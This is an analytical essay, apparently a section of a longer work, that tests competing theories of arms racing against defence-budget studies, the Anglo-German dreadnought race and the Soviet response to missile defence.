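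Private records can show whether leaders expressed the same fears in secret as in public, but they won't always show whether fear or greed drove a state's actions. Glaser points out that a state may justify greedy actions as self-defence and come to believe its own justification. Evidence that a state wanted to expand also doesn't prove that it wasn't afraid. He argues that historians would have to show that insecurity did not drive Germany's interest in war to discredit the spiral model for 1914.

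A cancelled programme would be a more direct test. If the builder gives up its shield, a rival that armed only because of the shield should slow down, whatever its leaders believed or claimed to believe. A rival that carries on was probably using the shield as an excuse, unless its new missiles have gained domestic supporters by then.

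## The case that rivals follow their own plans, tested on defence budgets

In 1979 Harold Brown, the American secretary of defense, told the House Budget Committee that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." His remark sums up the third position, that rivals follow their own plans. If so, a country neither provokes anyone by building a missile shield nor gets anything in return for giving one up.

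Brown's remark doesn't quite imply a reaction coefficient of zero. Suppose the Soviet budget grew by 8 in a year when the American budget rose by 10, and by 5 in a year when the American budget fell by 10. The Soviet Union built both times, as Brown said, but its budget grew by 3 more in the first year, when the change in the American budget was 20 higher. The coefficient is therefore 3/20, or 0.15.

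### Where arms programmes come from

Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, describe how a defence budget can grow without a rival prompting it. Officials start from last year's figure. The armed services and their political allies push for more, while other claims on public money keep the increase small. Research adds to the pressure, because a government that has developed a new weapon finds it hard not to buy it.

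A government may also build towards a fixed goal. If it has decided to own 300 missiles, it will keep building until it has them, whatever its rival does. But if its goal is to match its rival, its spending will follow the rival's, and the coefficient will be positive.

In *Defence Budgets in the Post-Cold War Era*, Skogstad (2015) describes several studies of the Cold War that favoured domestic explanations for military spending. Miroslav Nincic and Thomas Cusack linked higher American military spending to upcoming elections. Cusack and Michael Ward found that elections and the state of the economy explained American, Soviet and Chinese budgets better than foreign spending did. But when Charles Ostrom compared a domestic model with an arms-race model, both predicted superpower budgets only about as well as a random model, according to Kugler and colleagues.

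The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea of a nuclear arms race in two articles in 1974. He found that American spending on nuclear weapons had risen for about five years and then fallen, which a spiral would not produce. He also argued that American officials had repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s, so they could hardly have been responding to an exaggerated threat. Kugler and colleagues object that the fall in spending might have been part of a longer cycle, and that Wohlstetter had no Soviet spending figures to compare it with.

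Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) make a more recent version of this case in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, published the paper with funding from the Smith Richardson and Sarah Scaife foundations. They argue against critics who say that modernising American nuclear forces will start an arms race. They reviewed the main changes in American nuclear policy since the late 1960s and interviewed people who had taken part. They report virtually no evidence that American restraint led other countries to hold back. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, cited the American decision to put only one warhead on each land-based missile, which Moscow did not copy.

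Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that any sensible government takes its rival's forces into account, and they say that American programmes often responded to earlier Soviet ones. They also think that American inaction sometimes prompted the Soviet Union to act. If the United States armed because the Soviet Union had, the American coefficient was positive, and if the Soviet Union built more because the United States held back, the Soviet coefficient was negative. Their argument is essentially that the United States did not start the race, and much of it fits the deterrence model better than the view that rivals follow their own plans. Their interviews are better evidence of why the United States acted than of what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had acted differently.

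### The missile gap

A country can also react to weapons that don't exist. After the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about mass-producing missiles. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Then spy satellites photographed the Soviet launch sites. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high.

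The United States had meanwhile sped up its own missile programmes. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. By his account, it had reacted strongly to a Soviet force that was mostly imaginary. A researcher comparing the two countries' real missile forces would miss this reaction, because the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles for the American build-up to follow.

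Domestic politics also played a part. The US Air Force, which would operate the new land-based missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Kennedy administration kept building after the gap had disappeared, eventually settling on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If fear of an existing Soviet lead had been the only reason for the programme, it should have shrunk in late 1961. But McNamara also had to allow for missiles that the Soviet Union might build later, and it did go on to build a great many.

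### The superpowers' nuclear budgets

Kugler and colleagues tested the third position on American and Soviet spending from 1952 to 1976, which gave them 25 yearly observations. They counted only offensive strategic forces, meaning the missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads intended for all-out nuclear war. The Soviet figures are American estimates of what the same weapons would have cost to build in the United States. With *A* for American spending, *S* for Soviet spending and *t* for the year, their results were:

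$$A_t = 7.095 + 0.639\,A_{t-1} - 0.345\,S_t$$

$$S_t = 1.835 + 0.933\,S_{t-1} - 0.057\,A_{t-1}$$

The last number in each equation is the first-year response to the rival's spending. Each extra dollar of Soviet spending was associated with 34.5 cents less American spending, and each extra American dollar with about 6 cents less Soviet spending. The American equation uses Soviet spending from the same year because Moscow set its budget in January and Washington set its in July. Neither response is statistically significant by the usual standard. Kugler and colleagues also tried delays of up to five years, and the results were weaker. They concluded that the superpowers were hardly competing.

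The data can't support quite such a strong conclusion. Given the margin of error, the first-year Soviet response could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.18 and +0.07. Suppose it was really +0.05. That looks negligible, but in the second equation 93% of any change in Soviet spending carries over to the next year. If the United States kept its budget one dollar higher for good, the Soviet Union would add 5 cents in the first year, nearly 10 by the second and eventually

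$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.933} \approx 0.75$$

or 75 cents. A researcher looking only at the first year could mistake a strong but slow reaction for no reaction at all.

The figures for each country's effort leave room for a slow reaction of this kind. They show offensive strategic spending as a percentage of national output:

| Years | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
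| 1956–60 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1961–65 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 1966–70 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 1971–75 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Kugler and colleagues point out that the two countries moved in opposite directions, and they take this as evidence against a race. But the same pattern would also appear if the United States built a large lead in the 1950s and the Soviet Union spent the next fifteen years catching up. The researchers themselves suggest that the United States may have felt secure enough in its early lead to put off competing.

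They also found that each country's own past spending explained most of its current spending, and they credited this to internal pressures. But the largest of these was the need to replace worn-out weapons, which by their rough estimate accounted for about four fifths of Soviet strategic spending and slightly more than all of American strategic spending. A country that has to replace its missiles every fifteen or twenty years will have a steady budget even if it first bought them out of fear.

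Kugler and colleagues then infer that nuclear deterrence was not taking place, since they think deterrence requires each side to match the other's build-up. This doesn't follow, because a country may be afraid to attack an arsenal it doesn't intend to match. Their figures also leave out spending on missile defence, so they aren't direct evidence of how a rival responds to it.

### Neighbours' budgets since the Cold War

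Data on only two countries over 25 years make it hard to separate reaction from coincidence. Later researchers used data on more than a hundred countries. They mostly studied the defence burden, which is military spending as a share of national output, and asked whether a country's burden rises with the average burden of the countries around it. The results depend heavily on which countries go into that average and how much weight each one gets.

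Skogstad studied 124 countries from 1993 to 2008 and excluded formal allies from the comparison. When he counted only countries that share a land or sea border, a 10% rise in the neighbours' average burden was associated with a rise of about 2% in a country's own. The figure was also about 2% in the versions he prefers, which let strong military powers respond to distant countries as well. It rose to 6.3% when he counted every non-ally in the world and gave nearer ones more weight. Skogstad thinks the higher figure partly reflects a spurious relationship, and he finds it hard to believe that Bhutan reacts to Kyrgyzstan's budget.

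His figure also depends on allowing for lasting differences between countries. Some regions have high military spending for reasons that go back decades, so a single-year comparison will show high spenders next to other high spenders even if no country is reacting to another. For 1993 alone, the version based on bordering countries gives 3.7% instead of 2%.

Skogstad also tested some domestic explanations and found little support for them. Upcoming elections had no detectable effect on defence burdens, and economic growth had little or none. Countries with large civilian governments spent a smaller share of output on defence, although earlier writers had expected a larger one.

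Yesilyurt and Elhorst (2017), in *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures*, covered 144 countries from 1993 to 2007. Unlike Skogstad, they allowed for events that affect all countries in the same year. In their main results, a 10% rise in neighbours' burdens went with a 2.4% rise in a country's own burden in the same year. The link to a country's own past burden was stronger. A burden 10% higher in one year went with one 6.3% higher the next. These estimates imply that if the neighbours' rise lasted, the country's own burden would eventually be about 5% higher.

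The 2.4% seems to be weak evidence of provocation, because it may not come mainly from rivalry. Yesilyurt and Elhorst compared eight ways of deciding which countries matter to one another, including a list of sworn enemies drawn from data on armed conflicts. In the data they used for their main results, the enemies list on its own had almost no support, and adding it to a list of bordering countries made the fit worse. In the version that fitted best, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council responded to everyone. The enemies list may leave out rivals that never fought, but it should have improved the fit if the 2.4% came mainly from rivalry.

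Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, found something similar in 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. They used several conflict databases to identify which countries were mutually hostile. Rivals' spending had only a small effect on a country's own spending, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero. But spending by its whole "security web", all the neighbours and regional powers that affect its security, had a clear positive effect. They suggest that governments may be copying their neighbours' latest equipment without feeling threatened by it. Two studies with different data and methods have now found that countries' spending moves more clearly with their region's spending than with their enemies'.

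Danger from abroad still affects military budgets. William Nordhaus, John Oneal and Bruce Russett (2012) studied how spending in 165 countries responded to the risk of war from 1950 to 2000. They estimated that risk beforehand from factors such as distance, relative power, trade and democracy. When a country's risk of a deadly dispute with another state rose by one percentage point, its military spending rose by about 3%. This counts against the strongest form of the third position, in which budgets depend only on politics at home. A government might ignore most changes in a rival's budget but still respond to one that makes war seem more likely.

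### China and its neighbours

China's build-up should be a good test of provocation because it was large and visible. Chinese military spending rose from $23.4 billion in 1991 to $214.5 billion in 2015 in constant prices, according to *Asia-Pacific Demand for Military Expenditure* (2018), a study of 19 countries over those years. China's share of the region's military spending rose from 16.5% to 40.9%, while the combined share of six American allies, including Japan and South Korea, fell from 59.8% to 24.5%.

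The American allies as a group spent less as China spent more, after allowing for their economies, populations and trade. Countries without an American alliance did the same until 2001, but from 2002 their spending rose with China's. Results were more mixed in separate equations for individual countries. Japan, India and Australia increased their spending in response to China's, while Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines reduced theirs. South Korea, Pakistan, Malaysia and New Zealand showed no clear response.

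The researchers interpret the negative responses to mean that most countries did not see China as a threat and could rely on the spending of others. A simpler possibility is that something else gradually reduced the region's military budgets over the same period, such as a growing preference for civilian spending. Chinese spending in a given year is the same number for every country in the sample, and it rose almost continuously, so any such trend would look like a response to China. The effects of other countries' spending also disappeared when the researchers accounted for each country's own previous budget, although they think this adjustment hides real influences.

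Whether a study measures military spending or defence burden (spending as a share of output) matters a great deal. China's economy grew slightly faster than its military budget, so its defence burden fell from 2.35% to 1.94% during a ninefold build-up. A study that measures burdens would count this build-up as a reduction. By the same measure, China and Australia look like almost equal military powers in 2015.

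Fear of China does not explain all of the region's competition either. In 2014 the political scientists Adam Liff and John Ikenberry concluded that the security dilemma was an important cause, but not the only one. China and several of its neighbours claim the same islands and waters, and better knowledge of each other's intentions would not remove those disputes.

### Why budgets that rise together do not prove reaction

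Neighbouring countries often have the same reasons to spend more. When the price of oil rises, two oil exporters may both buy fighter jets because they can afford to. World military spending grew by 9.4% in 2024, to $2.7 trillion, with increases in every region, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The war in Ukraine raised budgets across much of Europe at once, so Germany's and Poland's rose together, though neither country was arming against the other. Yesilyurt and Elhorst removed worldwide shocks from their estimates, but not shocks to a single region.

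Alliances can push the figures in either direction. NATO members agreed in 2025 to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035, so their budgets will rise together as they move towards the target. But a country that trusts its allies to protect it may cut its own budget when theirs grow. An average that mixes allies with rivals can't separate a hostile reaction from these alliance effects.

Causation may also run both ways. Suppose country A changes its defence budget by 0.3 for every unit of change in country B's, and B never reacts to A. Each budget also fluctuates for its own reasons, and these fluctuations are equally large and unrelated to each other. A researcher who plots B's budget against A's will find a slope of 0.3/1.09, or about 0.28, and may conclude that A is provoking B. If B does react, also by 0.3, the slope will be 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55, nearly twice B's true response.

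Statistical methods can correct for this, but only with further assumptions. The Asia-Pacific study, for example, used measures such as the size of other countries' economies to isolate changes in their military spending. That works if a neighbour's economic growth affects a country's defence budget only through the neighbour's defence budget. But a government may well be alarmed by a neighbour's growing wealth before the neighbour spends more on its military. Dunne and colleagues warn that many of these methods also give misleading results if the same unexpected events affect several countries, and that many assume every country reacts equally strongly. When they divided their countries by income, the results differed between groups with no obvious pattern.

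Total budgets also don't show what a country buys, so a build-up may not show up in them. In the table above, the share of American output spent on offensive nuclear forces fell from 1.7% to 1.2% in the early 1960s, even though the United States was deploying hundreds of new missiles at the time.

### What the coefficient could be

Most of these estimates are in percentages, while the reaction coefficient is in units of money. To convert one to the other, multiply the percentage response by the ratio of the two budgets:

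$$\text{coefficient} = 0.2 \times \frac{\text{own budget}}{\text{rival's budget}}$$

Here 0.2 stands for a 2% response to a 10% rise, which can mean that a country hardly reacts to its rival or that it matches every extra dollar. If the country spends 20 and its only rival spends 100, the coefficient is 0.04, or 4 cents for each extra dollar. If the country spends 500, the coefficient is 1. Each neighbour has a smaller effect when there are several. With five neighbours that count equally, a 10% rise by one of them raises the average by only 2%, and the country's own burden by 0.4%.

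Percentages are more convenient for judging whether an arms race would run away. In Richardson's equations, a race dies out if the product of the two countries' reaction coefficients is below one. The ratio of the budgets cancels out of that product, so one can multiply the percentage responses directly. Suppose that two countries are each other's only neighbour, and that each eventually raises its spending by 5% in response to a lasting 10% rise by the other, as Yesilyurt and Elhorst's figures imply. The product is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The average country in these studies is therefore not in a runaway arms race, even if all of its response is provocation.

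The evidence for strong dissuasion is no better. The clearest negative responses come from the superpowers, where the margin of error is wide, and from Asia, where a long Chinese build-up coincided with many other changes. For the average rival over a single year, the most plausible coefficient is small and perhaps positive, but the evidence for a more precise estimate is weak. The coefficient could be considerably larger over a decade or more, as the Soviet figures show.

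An average may also be a poor guide to any particular rival. If one country in five matched its rival's increases in full and the other four ignored them, the average response would be 0.2, but no country would respond at that rate. India and Pakistan may be a pair that does respond to each other. Dunne and colleagues describe them as one of the few pairs for which researchers have repeatedly found an arms race of Richardson's kind, although even that result disappeared when the political scientist Ido Oren took account of how hostile the two countries were to each other. Greece and Turkey have been rivals for much longer, but many attempts to find an arms race between them have produced no clear evidence of one.

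## Battleship building before 1914

Naval building before 1914 is a better test of the three positions than total defence budgets, because governments published their building plans in budgets and laws, sometimes years ahead. Researchers can therefore often see what one side already planned to build when the other acted.

### The Naval Defence Act

In March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the British navy, asked the House of Commons for 70 new warships at a cost of £21.5 million. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, lists ten battleships, 42 cruisers and 18 torpedo gunboats, which the navy was to finish by April 1894. Hamilton wanted a fleet at least equal to any two others, which in practice meant those of France and Russia. He said France took nearly ten years to complete a battleship, while Britain would need four at most. The government hoped such a large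 and fast programme would discourage both rivals from competing, and Hamilton expected spending to fall as the ships neared completion.

Radical Liberals predicted an arms race. Keeling (2018) recounts in *British Liberal Internationalism in Retreat* that they accused the prime minister of playing poker with all Europe, with warships as the stakes. George Price, a Conservative and former naval captain, replied that the policy was one of "defence, not of defiance".

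The early evidence was mixed. Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies* records Hamilton's answer to an admiral who asked what other powers had done since the Act. France had begun seven ships, including four ironclads for coastal defence, and Russia had begun two battleships. But France had also dropped a first-class ironclad, and Russia had dropped two armoured cruisers and two sloops.

The Act looked worse a few years later, because by the time Britain had completed its ten battleships, France and Russia had begun twelve between them and planned three more. In 1894 Britain adopted another programme, costing over £31 million, and William Gladstone resigned as prime minister because he would not support it.

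So the Act did not bring the savings Hamilton had hoped for, but it's harder to say whether it provoked anyone. France and Russia began 12 battleships to Britain's ten. The reaction coefficient is 1.2 if they would have begun none without the Act, and zero if they would have begun all 12 anyway. Hamilton's speech suggests the true figure was well below 1.2. He said that France had almost stopped building armoured ships when torpedo boats appeared, and that new guns and explosives had revived battleship building before Britain acted. France also had other rivals, and two cruisers it began in 1894 belonged to a programme aimed at Italy and Germany.

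Historians disagree about whether Britain was reacting to a real danger. Keeling argues that officers who wanted a larger budget had largely invented British weakness. In *The Royal Navy and the 1889 Naval Defence Act*, Mullins and Beeler (2016) use naval intelligence reports to argue that nobody at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, found French and Russian shipbuilding alarming in the 1880s. If they are right, the Act owed more to domestic politics than to foreign rivals. It could still have alarmed those rivals. Roger Parkinson blames it for the naval arms race in his history of the late Victorian navy, according to *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*.

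### Tirpitz's risk fleet

Germany's challenge began with Admiral Tirpitz, who took over the Imperial Naval Office in 1897. The navy law of 1898 funded eleven battleships over seven years, and a second law in 1900 roughly doubled the planned fleet. Bönker (2015) writes in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* that Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones, which would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea.

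The German fleet was supposed to deter Britain even if it would lose a battle against the British fleet. Suppose Britain has 30 battleships, Germany has 20, and France and Russia have 25 between them. Britain could probably defeat Germany, but if it lost 12 ships, it would have only 18 left to face the other 25. Tirpitz reasoned that Britain wouldn't take that risk, so his plan became known as the risk theory. He also meant to use the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power.

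The theory relied on Britain having other enemies. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in between Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet. In the example above, Britain would no longer have had anyone to fear when left with 18 ships. Tirpitz had also counted on the Royal Navy being scattered around the world, but from 1904 Admiral John Fisher brought most of it home.

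A German fleet strong enough to deter Britain was also bound to frighten it. By 1900 Britain imported 58% of its calories, so a crippled navy could have meant hunger. Germany, which already had Europe's largest army, depended on the sea much less. In 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister for the navy, told the cabinet that Germany was building its fleet with a war against Britain in mind. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote in 1907 that German policy might only be confused, but that the danger was the same whatever Germany intended.

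Bönker finds that until well after 1906, Britain's naval building plans depended more on France and Russia, the defence of the empire, cost and new technology than on Germany.

### The *Dreadnought* and the scare of 1909

HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in February 1906, was so much more powerful than earlier battleships that the reference book *Jane's Fighting Ships* rated it equal to two or three of them. The new ship made Britain's many older battleships less valuable, which gave Germany a new chance to catch up. Tirpitz had heard about the plans from his naval attaché in early 1905 and by that autumn had decided, without consulting the chancellor or the treasury, to build similar ships.

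Germany's 1906 law fitted the new ships into the existing programme, at a rate of three large ships a year. But the ships were expensive, and the law raised planned spending by 35% over the law of 1900. Germany's reaction to the *Dreadnought* therefore looks strong when measured by spending, even though the number of ships suggests that it was keeping to its plan.

British naval spending did not rise from 1905 to 1908, the only such three-year period between 1889 and 1914 (International Churchill Society, 2017). In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed just one dreadnought (the name for any battleship of the new type) and one armoured cruiser for the following year.

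Germany instead passed a law in March 1908 that raised its building rate to four large ships a year for four years. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* explains that the law cut the official life of a battleship to 20 years, so older ships were due for replacement sooner. Tirpitz assured the Kaiser that the bill looked as small and harmless as possible.

Britain's naval attaché in Berlin sent word in the autumn of 1908 that the Germans had one more battleship under construction than expected, and many people in Britain suspected a secret acceleration. By December the Admiralty wanted at least six dreadnoughts. In fact, the shipbuilder Schichau had asked for an early contract on a ship planned for 1909, so that it wouldn't have to lay off workers in Danzig. German leaders, meanwhile, worried that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in a surprise attack,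 as it had tried to disable the Danish one at Copenhagen in 1807.

David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, then the ministers responsible for finance and trade, opposed the cost of more ships. The Conservatives campaigned under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait!" In The Spectator's *The Naval Situation* (1909), a letter writer was surprised by the near-panic, because not long before, people had generally agreed that the navy would be strong enough for at least two or three more years. The cabinet agreed to start four dreadnoughts and add four more if necessary, and Britain built all eight. The House of Lords rejected the budget that was to pay for them, mainly because of its taxes on the rich, and Parliament passed it only after an election.

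The table gives the number of dreadnought battleships for each year, from the History Learning Site. The dates seem to be launch dates, usually some months after construction began, so ships from the 1909 programme appear from 1910 onwards.

| Year | Britain | Germany | British total | German total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
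| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 26 | 16 |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 17 |

Britain had some reason for alarm. At the end of 1909 Germany was only one battleship behind, although Britain also had three battle cruisers (fast ships with battleship guns) from 1907. But these figures show no sign that Germany was secretly speeding up construction, and it launched only one battleship in 1910.

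### Why Germany turned back to its army

By 1912 many German leaders wanted to end the race. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped to improve relations with Britain, and in February the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin. Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. Britain saw little reason to promise neutrality in exchange for a superiority it already had. Bönker thinks the talks could not have succeeded, because neither side would accept a disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any compromise. Germany passed another navy law that year, which called for 41 battleships, 16 of them in reserve.

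Germany nevertheless began to give its army priority, partly because money was short. The national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and Bethmann Hollweg's predecessor, Bernhard von Bülow, resigned in 1909 after failing to get new taxes through parliament. Another reason was Russia's growing army, which threatened Germany directly. Critics of Tirpitz also argued that Britain could always outspend Germany at sea, and that the German fleet had only made Britain an enemy.

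British building probably helped those critics. If Britain had continued with two large ships a year, as the Admiralty proposed in 1907, it would have started eight over the next four years while Germany started 16. It would then have been hard to argue in Berlin that the race was hopeless. The fight over Britain's new taxes also showed that its government would accept a constitutional crisis to stay ahead.

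But British shipbuilding doesn't fully explain Germany's slowdown. Bülow had begun to doubt Tirpitz's strategy during the Balkan crisis of 1908–09, when the debt was already a problem and Britain had not yet approved its eight ships. The German law of 1908 had also set the higher building rate for only four years, so Germany had already planned to slow down after 1911. Without a Russian threat, Germany might have spent more of its money on ships.

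Germany gave up ground at sea but did not arm less overall. In Richardson's figures, the combined defence budgets of Germany and Austria-Hungary grew much faster after 1911 than before. If Britain dissuaded Germany from building battleships, some of the money may have gone into soldiers instead, who worried France and Russia more. Bönker argues that losing the naval race made German elites panic about their country's place in the world, and that without this panic they would not have taken the risks they did in July 1914. He doesn't think the race itself caused the decision for war.

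The German fleet failed as a deterrent too, since Britain entered the war. Counting battle cruisers and ships still under construction, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and Germany had 26, only four short of the 30 it needed for Tirpitz's ratio of two to three. The larger problem was that France and Russia were now on Britain's side.

### Which position fits the dates

Britain made its determination plain in 1909, and three years later Germany offered to accept second place at sea. This is reasonable but incomplete evidence that visible strength dissuades a rival from competing, because money and Russia also mattered, as explained above. It is poor evidence that naval strength deters attack, because neither fleet kept the other country out of the war.

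The clearest sign of provocation is Britain's reversal between December 1907 and early 1909. A dated British plan from before the German law of 1908 was much smaller than what Britain went on to build. The law added four ships, one a year for four years. If Britain would otherwise have started two large ships under the 1909 programme, the eight it did start included six extra, which gives a coefficient of 1.5 extra British ships for each ship the law added. If it would have started four, the coefficient is 1. Both figures may be too high, because Britain was responding to the whole German programme, and to ships that did not exist, as well as to the law.

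If Britain and Germany had each answered every new rival ship with more than one of their own, the race would have kept accelerating. It didn't because Germany hardly responded to the British ships of 1909. German leaders complained about the cost, kept to the building rate they had already set, and added a few ships in 1912.

The third position, that rivals follow their own plans, is most convincing for the early years. Britain was building against other countries when Germany passed the laws of 1898 and 1900, and it largely ignored those laws. Domestic pressures continued after that, and Bönker describes shipyards, newspapers and navy leagues on both sides that made large cuts almost unthinkable. But domestic support for larger navies can't easily explain why a Liberal government that wanted to spend less on ships in 1907 agreed to build eight in 1909.

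The timing therefore supports different explanations in different years. Until about 1906 Britain and Germany mostly followed their own plans, apart from Tirpitz's decision to copy the *Dreadnought*. In 1908 and 1909 German building provoked Britain to build more. After that, British building probably helped to restrain German building, along with debt and the Russian army.

Historians of the Royal Navy might object to the middle part of this account. Bönker notes that many of them now play down the German threat and explain British building by the needs of a worldwide empire, while historians of Germany still treat the race as real and serious. If those naval historians are right, Britain would soon have built more than two large ships a year anyway, and the coefficient for 1909 should be lower.

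## Missile defence from the ABM debate to Golden Dome

Unlike a battleship, which can shell a port or guard one, an interceptor does little except destroy missiles. If defensive weapons reassured rivals, a missile shield should worry them less than a fleet does. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin took roughly this view in 1967, when he asked whether a country did more for peace by relying on offensive systems or defensive ones. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, a Washington think tank's case for the American shield, notes the irony that American officials were turning against missile defence when Kosygin defended it. By 1983 the two governments had switched positions, with the United States praising missile defence and the Soviet Union calling it preparation for attack.

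### How a shield can help an attacker

A missile defence far too weak to stop a full attack may still stop most of the warheads that survive a first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 100 interceptors, each of which destroys its target 70% of the time. If the country attacks first with all of them, the interceptors stop about 70 warheads and 930 get through. Now suppose the rival attacks first and destroys all but 80 of the warheads. It can fire one interceptor at each of the 80, see which 24 are still coming, and fire its last 20 interceptors at those. It again stops about 70, but only 10 get through.

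Ten warheads could still destroy ten cities, so the prospect of facing only ten would hardly tempt a sane leader into war. But the opposing country's planners worry that, in a crisis, a rival who expects to lose ten cities may take more risks than one who expects to lose 80.

The rival can restore its old threat in several ways. To land 80 warheads against 100 interceptors, it now needs 150 to survive a first strike. If the strike destroys 92% of its warheads, it needs a force of 1,875, which is 875 more than it has. But if it puts its missiles on trucks and submarines so that 15% survive instead of 8%, it needs no extra warheads. A shield may therefore provoke a large build-up or a small one, depending on what cheaper alternatives the rival has.

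American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences, so Soviet officials who made this complaint about American shields weren't simply inventing it. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes a 1983 US intelligence estimate that Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack but would see considerable value in them against a weakened retaliation.

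### Moscow's interceptors and the 1972 treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow. American officials cited Soviet defences as a reason to develop missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The first of these missiles, Minuteman III, entered service in 1970 with three warheads, so a defence against 100 missiles would now have to stop 300 warheads.

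Multiple warheads were also useful regardless of Soviet defences, because they let one missile hit several targets. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty kept those defences very small, but the United States continued to fit multiple warheads to its missiles for years afterwards. Moscow's interceptors probably helped to get the programme approved, but it no longer depended on them.

The United States had been developing its own shield, called Nike-X. McNamara, the defence secretary, said openly that the Soviet Union would respond by adding missiles, and could cancel out the shield for less than it cost. Trachtenberg and colleagues point out that the United States gave up on protecting its population partly because it expected this reaction. In this case, a growing offensive force, the Soviet missiles, dissuaded a rival from pursuing a defence.

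The ABM Treaty let each side defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept Moscow's defences. The United States opened a site in North Dakota in October 1975 and closed it four months later, when Congress stopped paying for it.

Supporters of the ABM Treaty expected that without shields to overcome, neither side would need many more missiles. But Trachtenberg and colleagues cite Heritage Foundation figures that put Soviet strategic warheads at about 2,000 in 1972 and about 12,000 in 1990. They believe Moscow signed the treaty to free money for missiles and to limit a competition in which the United States was ahead.

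The increase in Soviet warheads is good evidence that giving up a missile shield doesn't stop a rival's build-up. But the Soviet Union might have built even more warheads if the United States had deployed a large shield. The United States was also multiplying its own warheads in those years, so Soviet planners had more than missile defence to react to.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme that he promised would stay within the ABM Treaty. By June 1986 some 6,500 American academics and graduate students had pledged not to work on it, arguing that it would lead to more offensive weapons and a race to build defences.

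Soviet leaders condemned Reagan's plan at once but took longer to act. Podvig traced their decisions through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry. In the third quarter of 1983, the commission that oversaw Soviet arms production held about 20 meetings, and Podvig could not link the subject of any of them to the plan. Another commission, under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, concluded that nobody was likely to field even prototype beam weapons before about 2000.

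The largest response came on 15 July 1985, when the Soviet leadership approved two groups of projects. D-20 covered ground-based defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a shield, but did not commit to deploying one. SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet space project, even the Mir space station, probably because the industry hoped to make its funding more secure.

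Podvig's account makes it possible to compare when the main military projects began with what became of them:

| Project | Begun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A-135, interceptors around Moscow | Approved 1978 | Experimental service from 1989 |
| Skif, a laser to attack satellites | 1976 | Test craft failed to reach orbit in May 1987; work stopped by September |
| Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket for fighter aircraft | November 1984 | The interceptor never flew |
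| IS-MU, an improved anti-satellite weapon | By 1984 | In service from 1991 to 1993 |
| Naryad-V, an anti-satellite weapon launched from missile silos | 1985 | One flight test, in 1990 |
| Albatros, a gliding warhead | 1987 | Two flight tests in 1990 and another in 2004 |

Kontakt is the clearest reaction in the table, but it was a reaction to an American anti-satellite weapon rather than to SDI. The Soviet government approved Kontakt, a similar weapon, two weeks after the United States tested its own for the second time.

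Soviet policy changed after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan refused to limit SDI and a deal on deep nuclear cuts collapsed. Two days later the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence. By July 1987 the military and the defence industry had proposed missiles with shorter engine burns, missiles that spun so a laser couldn't heat one spot, and better decoys. One design gave the huge SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face many targets early in the flight. Podvig (2013) reports a Soviet estimate that such countermeasures would cost at most 5% as much as a Soviet version of SDI.

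The Soviet leadership now felt safe enough to drop its objections, and that December it signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. It never deployed the missile countermeasures of 1987, which were meant for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The military had planned to build them into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s.

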